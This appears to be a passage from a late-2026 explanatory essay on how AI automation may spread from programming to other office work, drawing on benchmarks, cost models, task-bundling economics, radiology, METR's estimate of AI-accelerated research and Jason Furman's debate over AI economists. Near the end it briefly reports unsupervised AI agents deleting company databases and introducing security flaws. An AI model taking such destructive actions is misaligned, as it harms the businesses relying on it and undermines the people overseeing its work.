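Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for training AI, argued in *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025) that the automation of programming would start early and finish late. They expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, as it now does at the leading AI companies. Like TPRI, they did not expect this to eliminate most programmers' jobs, because earlier tools had not. Compilers, for example, already produce nearly all the code that computers run directly. They expected engineers to spend more of their time planning, testing and coordinating with other teams.

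Erdil and colleagues define full automation as the point at which a technology company no longer needs anyone with software expertise. An AI that met this standard would have to do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, including talking to customers who can't explain what they want, so it could also do much of everyone else's office work. They conclude that software engineers may be among the earliest office workers to see AI take over much of their work, and among the latest whom it replaces completely.

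They again see scoring as the obstacle. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it is much harder to score whether the code will be easy to maintain or whether an early decision will prove impossible to reverse. In 2025 they thought that reinforcement learning produced models that were good at the tasks they had practised and poor at others, and they blamed a shortage of rich, varied environments. Their company builds such environments, so they have a commercial reason to call this shortage the bottleneck. Later results from Surge AI, which also sells such tasks, support their view that good practice tasks are valuable, though the skills learned from 1,700 tasks transferred more widely than their account would suggest.

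Their argument shows that the last part of an engineer's job to be automated needs very general ability. It is weaker on which jobs will be fully automated first, because the last part of other jobs may need that ability too. Ruth has to persuade customers to pay and answer an auditor's questions, and an agent that can do both may not be far from one that can work out what a software customer wants. Her job would be fully automated first only if its hardest tasks are easier than an engineer's. Still, the argument is right that automation can reach other jobs before it has taken over all of programming. AI could take over routine clerical jobs completely while it still does only part of Tom's.

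### How well AI does office tasks

Tests of AI on office work measure what models can do however they learned it, so they avoid the question of transfer. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations and would take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because Grok's work occasionally included the model's name.

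The best model in that study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Kahn reported that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had matched the experts overall and beaten them in many fields. Some of the early weakness came from models checking their work poorly. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its finished files, it viewed them as images in 97 per cent of attempts, up from 15 per cent, and its results improved by 5 percentage points.

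The scores are less reliable than they look, because experts agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, when chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts in 66 per cent of cases. A grader that disagrees with one expert may agree with another, so Kahn overstates the problem in concluding that an automatic check on professional work could be wrong a third of the time. Still, the disagreement shows that such work is much harder to score than code. Comparing two pieces of work took an expert more than an hour on average. At that rate, scoring the 14,000 attempts in Mehta and colleagues' training run would take one person about seven years.

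GDPval also leaves out much of what a job involves. Each task comes with all the information needed, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on a company's own software, on much tacit knowledge (which people gain through practice and seldom write down), or on communication between people, such as Ruth's calls to customers.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), measures how often AI agents' work on complete, paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

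The sixteenfold rise in 13 months is the best evidence here for Shumer's view that ability in other work is quickly following ability in programming. But it comes from freelance projects, which differ from employees' jobs. A client who hires a freelancer has already decided what to buy and separated it from the rest of the business, while an employee often has to do that too. Nearly three in five results also fell short, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all.

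AI models score lower on harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design. The best model at its launch in early November scored 12 per cent. Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be worth its price, and left out government, insurance and real estate. The score therefore measures the limits of AI on difficult specialist work and has little bearing on routine jobs. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that the strongest models already cost too much for many tasks. An agent might be able to do Ruth's reconciliation and still be too expensive to use for it, at least until prices fall.

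Average scores also don't show how often a model fails at something it can usually do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of the same question.

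The difference matters for work made of many small judgments. If a reconciliation needed 20 of them and an agent got each one right 97 per cent of the time, it would get all 20 right only 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰), assuming that the errors are independent and nothing catches them. Ruth's matching balances would catch some.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so their results exaggerate how often AI fails at easy questions in general. They also tested models on single questions without tools, so the results don't show how well an agent corrects itself during a long task. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Such errors matter more for automating the work of a clerk who reads scanned invoices than for automating programming, which involves almost entirely text.

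*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) came closer to testing a job. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its general index. One research group's standard can't represent all employers, but GDPval doesn't use any employer's standard. Missing context may explain part of the gap between the two results, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out background that a professional would have to find.

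## Other routes from programming to the rest of the office

Automation could spread from programming to other office work even if models learned nothing about accounts or law from practice on code. Cheap code makes it worth writing software for tasks that office staff still do by hand. AI that programs well can also help build better AI, which is then better at other work. And automating the junior jobs in an occupation may give employers a reason to automate the senior ones.

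### Software for small tasks

Most offices have work that a program could do but that nobody has paid a programmer to automate. Suppose staff at an American freight company spend 500 hours a year copying delivery details from emails into a billing system. At $40 an hour, this costs the company $20,000 a year. A $150,000 program would take seven and a half years to pay for itself, and by then the company may have replaced the billing system, but a $15,000 program would pay for itself in nine months.

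Somebody also has to check the program's output and keep it working. If checking takes 100 hours a year, or $4,000, and upkeep costs another $4,000, the yearly saving falls to $12,000. The cheap program then takes 15 months to pay for itself, which most companies would accept, and the expensive one takes 12.5 years.

Cheaper programs also make many more tasks worth automating. Ignoring the cost of checking and upkeep, a company that wants its money back within two years would buy a $150,000 program only if it replaced work costing at least $75,000 a year. At $40 an hour, that is 1,875 hours, or nearly one full-time job. For a $15,000 program, the threshold is under four hours a week. Every task in Ruth's week takes longer than that, although no ordinary program could persuade a customer to pay.

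These prices are invented, and it is far from certain that agents will cut the real ones tenfold. Coding takes at most 61 per cent of developers' time in the studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, so even free coding would cut the price only from $150,000 to about $58,500, and the program would take nearly three years to pay for itself. The rest of the price covers finding out what the staff need, testing the program and connecting it to other systems. Much of that cost could disappear if the staff built the tool themselves, because they wouldn't have to explain the task to a contractor.

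Some office workers now use AI agents to write code. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the text that Codex produced for the company's business staff. Code takes up a lot of text, so its share of their working time is probably lower. OpenAI also sells Codex, and its staff can use it far more freely than most office workers can.

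Anthropic's Claude Cowork brought similar abilities to paying customers in January 2026. It lets users build apps quickly, organise files and sort data, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026), and Anthropic developed it with AI's help. Anthropic then added 11 plugins that adapt Claude to particular kinds of work, such as sales, finance or law. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* gives the example of a sales team that connects Claude to its customer records, teaches it the company's sales process and sets up commands for research or follow-up calls. One of the plugins helps users make their own.

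Investors thought this would hurt companies that sell software. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Green, Li and Papanikolaou (2026) found that, around the launch of the plugins, the share prices of firms whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse than others. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so the result suggests they expected some customers to use AI in place of those products. A seller of online legal databases would have more to fear than Ruth's wholesaler, which delivers its goods by lorry.

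The study is evidence about investors' expectations, which can change quickly. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that shares in companies that make software for large businesses rebounded somewhat when Anthropic formed partnerships with some of them. Ed Yardeni, who runs a market research firm, told clients it was too soon to know how useful the tools would be, according to Good Morning America. The analyst Dan Ives pointed out that companies with thousands of employees have built their procedures around other products and can't switch quickly. The fall in share prices doesn't show whether investors expected customers to build their own tools or to buy Anthropic's, and only the first would be a case of cheap custom software.

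Cheap software will matter much only if companies have many small tasks that follow clear rules, and staff who can tell when a program has gone wrong. The first condition seems easy to meet, but the second is harder because unsupervised agents often introduce security weaknesses. Still, AI only has to write the program, not do the office task itself. The finished program can then run every month without a model, so the high price of the strongest models matters less. If the task needs judgment, the program has to pass that part to a person or a model, and automation again depends on how good models are at office work.

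### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies employ many programmers, who write training code, run experiments and fix what breaks. If agents speed up this work, better models arrive sooner. Since the same models do programming and office work, this faster progress could bring forward the automation of accounting, even if nobody works on accounting specifically.

Evidence from the leading companies conflicts. In October 2026 Google reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its research. Its internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt, and Google credited an unusually good result for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. Less than two months later, Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu credited AI's help for the lab's progress and faster release schedule, according to The News International.

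Kavukcuoglu and the October report could both be right. The report's finding concerns the whole research process, and AI can be a major factor in particular improvements without making that process much faster. A lab can also release models more often without improving them any faster. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it was a formal safety assessment and Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion in an interview, but it can't rule out a change since then.

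The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with unusually deep access. The team examined results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

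The estimate varies a great deal with the method. The table shows how long an advance that used to take three years would take under each version, if the new pace continued.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Time for the same advance |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 2.0 times | 18 months |
| METR, lowest analysis of the benchmarks | 1.1 times | 33 months |
| METR, highest analysis of the benchmarks | 2.9 times | 12 months |
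| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | 26 months |
| AI Futures Project, the part due to AI | 1.7 times | 21 months |

The last figure comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They inferred it from METR's estimates, so it is not a second measurement, and it is wrong if those estimates are wrong. It is roughly AI's share of a doubling if AI is responsible for 80 per cent of it on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

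The result surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. They concluded that their model was wrong and now expected AI that can do all white-collar work to arrive much sooner. That is a reasonable response to good evidence, but a result that looked so unlikely beforehand is also a reason to check the measurement. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers.

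A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find ways to get more from the same computing power. If the second source provided half of the earlier progress, and the first has not sped up, the second must run three times as fast to double the total. If it provided two-thirds, it must run two and a half times as fast.
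2. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiments). With the same amount of experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up as well, which gives a range of four to nine.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore puts the present figure at around ten, with a lot of uncertainty.

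Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar figure of about 12, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. The second step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that extra labour can make up fairly well for a shortage of experiments. Demirer and his co-authors estimated that code and human effort make up for each other much less well in ordinary software development. If the same were true of researchers and experiments, even unlimited labour would raise the rate of discovery by only about a quarter, and AI could not have doubled Anthropic's progress by saving researchers' time. So either labour can make up for other shortages better in AI research than in ordinary software development, or AI is helping in some other way, such as by choosing better experiments, or METR's estimate is too high. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further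 acceleration over the next year, which favours the first two explanations.

Faster research at AI companies matters for Ruth only if it improves models at her kind of work. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which computers can score. Progress on less clear-cut office work depends partly on the accountants and lawyers who write practice tasks and judge the results. An agent that speeds up experiments doesn't make these people read faster. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, though outsiders can't check most of it. How much of the gain reaches the rest of the office is much less certain.

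### Up the career ladder

Programmers, lawyers and accountants usually start with simple tasks and move to harder ones as they gain experience. In an economic model from November 2026, Meghana Gaur shows that automating one occupation can lead to more automation higher up the same career path.

One way automation could spread from programming to other office work starts with a shortage of experienced workers. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy in which young workers learn in junior jobs and older workers use what they have learned. When employers automate junior tasks, a larger share of a career's pay comes late. People generally prefer money sooner, so fewer choose the career and the supply of experienced workers falls.

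Suppose trainee accountants earn $40,000 a year and senior ones $100,000, and a young person values a dollar in the senior years at half a dollar today. Accounting is then worth $40,000 + $50,000 = $90,000 to them, while a job with steady pay of $58,000 is worth $58,000 + $29,000 = $87,000. If automation cuts the trainee's pay to $30,000 and raises the senior's to $110,000, total pay is the same, but accounting is worth only $30,000 + $55,000 = $85,000. The young person takes the steady job, and in ten years there is one fewer senior accountant.

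Asriyan and his co-authors find that if automating junior tasks saves little money, the loss of experienced workers can outweigh the saving and lower the economy's output in the long run. In their model, the change is still Pareto efficient, meaning no policy could make some people better off without making others worse off, so they don't conclude that governments should prevent it.

A shortage of senior workers would give companies more reason to automate senior work, even if AI had become no better at it, because it would raise the price of those workers' time. Suppose a $150,000 program saves 500 hours a year of a senior accountant's time. At $100 an hour, the program pays for itself in three years. If a shortage raises the price to $125 an hour, it pays for itself in less than two and a half.

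Evidence for the start of this chain is fairly good. Borri and colleagues measured the exposure of 1,784 American companies to AI agents by how closely their share prices followed weekly growth in the use of agents, and compared this with 34.8 million of the companies' job advertisements. After Anthropic released a more capable version of its coding agent in September 2025, companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher advertised 4.5 per cent fewer non-senior jobs over six months than would otherwise be expected. The effect on senior jobs was not statistically significant. Exposure had no such link with total advertising before the release, which makes agents a more likely cause. But share prices reflect investors' beliefs, and employers may again have acted on what they expected agents to do.

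The fall extended beyond software. In the study's wider analysis, more exposed companies advertised fewer jobs in all five broad industries, and the estimate was largest in health. This also fits an older concern about career ladders. Research described in UCLA Anderson Review links automation to a decline in the jobs workers need to move up, and to pessimism about future pay even among people whose own jobs are secure.

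Nobody has yet observed the later part of the chain, in which a shortage of senior workers leads companies to automate senior work. It would also be slow, because hiring fewer trainees in 2026 would reduce the supply of senior accountants only in the 2030s. Companies might find other ways to train beginners before then, such as having them check agents' work from the start. And if AI improves as quickly at office work as METR's estimate suggests it is improving on well-defined tasks, it could do much of the senior work before a shortage develops. The career ladder would matter most if AI's progress slowed, because companies would then be short of experienced people and have weaker tools to replace them.

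## What holds automation back outside software

Better models, cheap custom programs and a shortage of senior staff would all make automating office work more attractive. But an employer still has to decide, task by task, whether AI is cheaper than a person after paying someone to make its output good enough to use.

### The cost of an acceptable result

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, turn this decision into a rule. Both work at micro1, a company that supplies experts to help train AI models. Suppose a task takes a person one hour at an hourly wage of w. AI needs computing that costs c for each acceptable result, including failed attempts. It also needs v hours of a person's time to check and correct the result, which is the review cost. AI is the cheaper choice when:

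c + w × v < w

If a task takes a person an hour at $60 and the AI uses $2 of computing, AI saves money as long as checking and correction take less than 58 minutes. Suppose checking takes 15 minutes and one result in four has to be redone, which takes an hour. Checking and correction then average 30 minutes, and the task costs $32 instead of $60. If three in four have to be redone, the average is 60 minutes and the task costs $62, more than it would without AI.

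Cheaper computing would hardly change this example, because even free computing would raise the limit on checking and correction only from 58 minutes to 60. The price of computing matters more for the strongest models. If it were $30, the limit would be half an hour.

Esposito and Zhang's rule uses a single wage, but in many offices a senior person checks a junior's work. If AI does an hour of work that a trainee would have done for $60, a partner who costs $300 an hour might check it. The partner would have checked the trainee's work too, so only the extra checking time should count against AI. AI saves money only if that extra time is less than 12 minutes.

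The rule also leaves out the cost of connecting AI to a company's records. Esposito and Zhang note that where the connection doesn't exist, future savings have to cover that cost too. Ruth's wholesaler faces this problem with its warehouse records. Kahn thinks the problem is worse in large organisations, which often can't link their data and software. Kahn adds that those in banking, law and health care won't let agents run a process until they can monitor and audit what the agents do.

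### Checking work that has no tests

Kahn's objection to Shumer is that most office work lacks the automatic tests that code has. There are "no compilers for law", he writes, and no unit tests for a treatment plan, so a person has to spend time checking the work.

Code is easier to check than legal work, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Kahn notes that code can pass its tests and still be slow or insecure, and some legal work is easy to check. Thinking Aides' *O-Ring Automation*, a post on a personal blog, describes a lead-poisoning case involving the Chicago Housing Authority in which a lawyer's briefs cited cases that an AI had invented. She and the senior partner who signed off were both sanctioned. A program could have looked up those citations in seconds, but a lawyer has to judge whether a real case supports the argument, and Kahn is right about that part of the work.

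AI can still be cheap enough to use when there is no test for its work. Reading a contract usually takes less time than drafting one, so AI can satisfy the cost rule even when a lawyer reads every line. Kahn concludes that AI will remain an assistant in many occupations. That may be true, but an assistant can also let an employer cut staff, as AI help with bank statements could at Ruth's wholesaler.

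Errors that reviewers miss are a bigger problem. Kahn argues that reviewers become complacent as AI's mistakes become rarer, and that the mistakes are hard to spot because AI presents them well and fails in ways people don't. Suppose an AI gets one document in ten wrong and an alert reviewer catches nine in ten of those, so one document in a hundred goes out with an error. If a better AI gets only one in fifty wrong but the reviewer, now less alert, catches half of those, one document in a hundred still goes out with an error.

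The rule should also include the cost of missed errors. Suppose a missed error costs $100,000 on average, and a person working alone misses one in every 4,000 tasks, for an expected loss of $25 per task. If AI and its reviewer miss one in every 2,000, the expected loss is $50, and the extra $25 cuts the time allowed for checking and correction from 58 minutes to 33. If they miss one in every 1,000, AI costs more than the person however little time checking and correction take. Including missed errors can also favour AI, if it makes fewer costly errors than the person it replaces.

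Some of these losses fall on individual professionals, because a lawyer or doctor who signs faulty work can be sued or lose their licence, whoever drafted it. They therefore have a reason to check the work for longer than the employer's costs alone would justify.

### Jobs that are hard to split

Even if AI satisfies the cost rule for one task, the employer still has to separate that task from the rest of the job, which may be expensive. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks is cheap, so AI does one and the job narrows. Employment can then fall if customers don't buy much more when the price drops. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the person, who keeps the whole job.

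Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, writes in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that some jobs are strong bundles of tasks partly because employers often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. His co-author, Yanhui Wu, spent time with a Chinese customer service company that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The company still needed people to notice what customers left unsaid and to keep complaints from reaching social media. A senior manager said switching between AI and people would cost too much.

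Bundles are also stronger when doing one task makes a person better at another, or when nobody can tell whose contribution caused a failure. If a person signs an AI-drafted document that turns out to be wrong, banks and regulators want to know whom to hold responsible.

Garicano contrasts accountants with the clerks who work beside them. A well-known 2013 study estimated a 94 per cent chance that accountants' and auditors' work would be automated. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that their numbers will grow by 5 per cent through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falls by 6 per cent. Accountants apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that other people rely on. Clerks record and reconcile transactions, tasks that are easier to separate from the rest of the job.

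Clerks who keep their jobs may do better than feared. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, reports David Autor and Neil Thompson's research on an earlier round of automation, when computers took over the same kinds of routine task from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks' wages rose and inventory clerks' wages fell, because the two groups were left with different work. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains that a clerk left with the unusual cases and the clients needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise even as jobs disappear.

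In a formal paper, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Joshua Gans finds that bundling can also save the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, an audit still needs a partner's signature, but it may not need the trainee who prepared the file. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano said the real threat to workers is unbundling. If coordinating people and AI becomes cheaper, jobs that are safe now could lose most of their tasks.

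### The value of the tasks that remain

Garicano and his co-authors ask whether a task can be separated from a job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) examines how automating a task affects the rest of the job. It builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of each task to get the quality of the product, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

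In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas works through the version by Gans and Goldfarb. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among n tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose a lawyer works 40 hours a week and spends ten hours each on reviewing documents, researching cases, drafting and advising clients. If the quality of each task is 1, output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

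If AI takes over the documents and the research at the same quality, the lawyer has 20 hours for each of the other two tasks. The quality of those two tasks doubles, so output is 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The table continues the example.

| Tasks AI does | Lawyer's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
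| 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | none | 1 |

AI doesn't even have to match the lawyer. If it takes over k of the n tasks, output rises as long as its quality, as a multiple of the lawyer's original quality, is above:

((n − k) / n)^((n − k) / k)

If AI does two of the four tasks, it helps as long as it is more than half as good as the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate how many workers AI will displace in jobs like this.

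The result depends heavily on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality. If quality rises only with the square root of the time, output doubles instead of quadrupling, and AI has to be at least 71 per cent as good as the lawyer. Ruth would gain less still, since a customer who won't pay after one phone call may not pay after four. Imas points out that better work doesn't guarantee more jobs either, because employment also depends on the elasticity of demand.

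The last row of the table is the most worrying for workers. While AI does the last task only as well as the lawyer originally did, the firm gets four times the output by keeping her on it full-time. To match her, AI would have to do the task four times as well as she used to, or somewhat less well once the firm counts the salary it would save. The lawyer becomes more valuable until AI reaches that level, after which the firm has no reason to keep her.

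Employers also have more to gain from automating a job's last task than any earlier one. Imas compares two companies that could each spend $10 million to automate a task. One would still need a worker for 19 other tasks, while the other could eliminate the whole job. A commenter on the essay concluded that companies might leave such jobs alone for years and then eliminate them almost overnight. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at the greatest risk, even if AI does none of those tasks today.

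### Radiology since 2016

Radiology is the usual test of these ideas. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that radiologists are in greater demand than before, that the American College of Radiology calls the shortage a crisis, and that some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month. The College also lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared, so hospitals did not lack tools.

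Radiology is a strong bundle, meaning its tasks are hard to separate. Radiologists find abnormalities, compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them to other doctors and sign the report. Garicano says a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, he says Hinton mistook automating the reading of scans for automating the whole job.

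The time needed to check AI output has also held automation back. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses CheXpert, an AI system for reading chest X-rays. When its assessment differed from the radiologist's, she could accept the software's best statistical guess or trust her own judgment, but she couldn't discuss the case with it. A radiologist then still has to read the scan carefully, so the tool may save her little time.

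Radiology is weaker evidence than people often suggest. An ageing population needs more scans, which explains part of the shortage of radiologists, and the same tools might have reduced employment if demand had stayed flat. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that several features of the field make it a poor guide to others. One is regulation, which requires a licensed doctor to sign the report whatever the software can do. Most cleared products also do one narrow task, such as measuring an organ or flagging an urgent scan. An agent that reads the patient's history, compares earlier scans and drafts the report would be a harder test of the radiologist's bundle of tasks.

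### Decide, execute, deliver

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, offer a more general reason to expect jobs to survive. They think most knowledge work has the same three layers as software development, which are deciding, executing and delivering. They expect better models to shrink the execution layer without removing the other two.

They expect the deciding layer to last because once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can have it made just as cheaply, so it no longer gives a company an advantage and people move on to harder decisions. They expect the delivery layer to last partly because AI is still unreliable and partly because societies can choose, through law and professional norms, to keep people accountable. They compare a future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

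Garicano argues that somebody must have the authority to decide what contracts leave open, such as who goes first when an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day. Other people accept the decision partly because they can sue, dismiss or blame the person who made it. Garicano grants that AI could acquire this authority in principle, but says that the courts, registries and licensing rules it would need don't exist.

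Narayanan and Kapoor argue that other professions should be better protected from layoffs than software because they have more rules. Software has very few regulatory barriers and AI is furthest along there, yet AI has not caused mass layoffs.

One reply is that if AI companies worked on code first, as Shumer says, slow progress in law or accounting may show only that they started on those fields later. That is a good reason not to treat every delay as a permanent barrier, but it doesn't undermine the inference, which rests on what happened to jobs in software, where AI companies tried hardest.

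Differences in demand are a more serious problem for the inference from software to other office work. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the long growth in programming jobs to demand for software, which has increased a millionfold. By contrast, they say, machines eliminated most farming jobs because people can eat only so much. Invoice processing is more like farming. Software could be the easiest office work to automate and still offer some of the most secure jobs, so its record is weak evidence about occupations with a fixed amount of work.

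AI is also moving into the outer layers. Agents already run tests and fix what fails, and developers use other agents to look for security flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Nadella, answer that people will move up to harder decisions. People may keep that work, but fewer of them may be needed, because a company with 100 engineers doesn't need 100 people to decide its strategy.

The remaining reply, reported in a Carnegie Endowment paper on the debate over AI and jobs, is the worry that competition from businesses built around AI will force others to replace staff faster. For the $60 task discussed earlier, a careful company pays $32, including half an hour of checking and correction, while a rival that skips the checking pays $2. Narayanan and Kapoor think cases of unsupervised agents deleting company databases make the news because they are rare, and that these cases teach other developers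 to be careful.

That is plausible for software, where a deleted database is hard to miss. But a careless law firm's client may not discover a bad contract until a dispute years later, and the firm can win business in the meantime. In work like this, checking will last only if regulators, insurers or well-informed clients insist on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for the delivery layer is therefore partly a recommendation about law and policy, and its forecast will be wrong if governments don't follow that recommendation.

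### Replacing the president's economists

Economic analysis is a good test of automation outside software because no compiler can check it and much of it ends in a judgment. In October 2026 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, released Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Furman built it in his spare time using Claude, with some checks by Codex and a little help from research assistants. Work on that scale used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget.

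Furman told Irwin that if he ran the Council today and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI, he would regretfully choose the AI. He also said that with fact-checking agents, "what comes out is completely reliable". If he is right, checking facts in economics no longer takes much human time, and one of Kahn's obstacles is smaller than it seemed. But Furman was describing his own project, and a recommendation can be bad even when the figures behind it are correct.

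Furman (2026) responds to objections from many economists in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the 35 people at the Council of Economic Advisers did when he chaired it. He thinks AI under senior direction could do 95 per cent of the junior job he held there under President Clinton, but could not have done his later job as chair, which was mostly meetings, speeches, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

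Furman's account fits the three layers, but at the Council of Economic Advisers different people occupy different layers. Juniors mostly execute, so a model that compresses the middle layer removes their jobs and leaves the chair's intact. But Furman thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, which coordinates policy across the government, are probably safer than some senior economists at his old Council, because the junior staff spend their time running meetings and building coalitions.

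His critics mostly pointed to parts of the work that a list of tasks leaves out. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council under President Biden, wrote that presidents want to know how a set of figures fits their agenda, and that AI is bad at reading the room. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) also quotes Claudia Sahm, who once worked for Furman, on where senior economists will come from if nobody hires junior ones.

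A Chinese report on the dispute, 凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), summarises a longer reply that Sahm wrote for Bloomberg. She argues that the Council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, which people do and AI models often don't. The economist Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he had ever done was to write a memo there in the 1960s against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal. Many staff economists are on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve, so they have less to lose by saying no than a political appointee does. Better models wouldn't remove this advantage, because it comes from the economists' position rather than their skill at analysis.

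Furman accepts part of this. He thinks AI could mostly reproduce what the Council did, but he distinguishes that from what it ought to do in future. His estimate is a thought experiment, since nobody has run the Council with ten people. Casey Mulligan, however, who served on the Council under President Trump, built AI tools at two federal offices and says that both needed more economists afterwards, because faster and better research led officials to ask for more of it.

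## How far it has spread by late 2026

Furman was thinking about one office of 35 people, and Mulligan had worked in two, so judging how far automation has spread requires figures on many employers. AI use has spread well beyond programmers, though most people outside software still use it lightly. Its effect on jobs is much narrower and appears mainly in the hiring of young people. There is no sign yet that office workers in general are losing their jobs.

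### Who uses agents

The most detailed figures on agents come from OpenAI, which sells them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of the company's agent, Codex, with the use of its chatbot, ChatGPT, up to June 2026. It covers people with personal accounts, people whose employers pay for accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. The table gives the share of active users in each group who had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and Codex's share of the tokens that the two products wrote for them. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write.

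| Group | Users who used Codex (%) | Codex's share of the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | under 1 | 16.5 |
| Employers' accounts | 17.3 | 63.3 |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8 |

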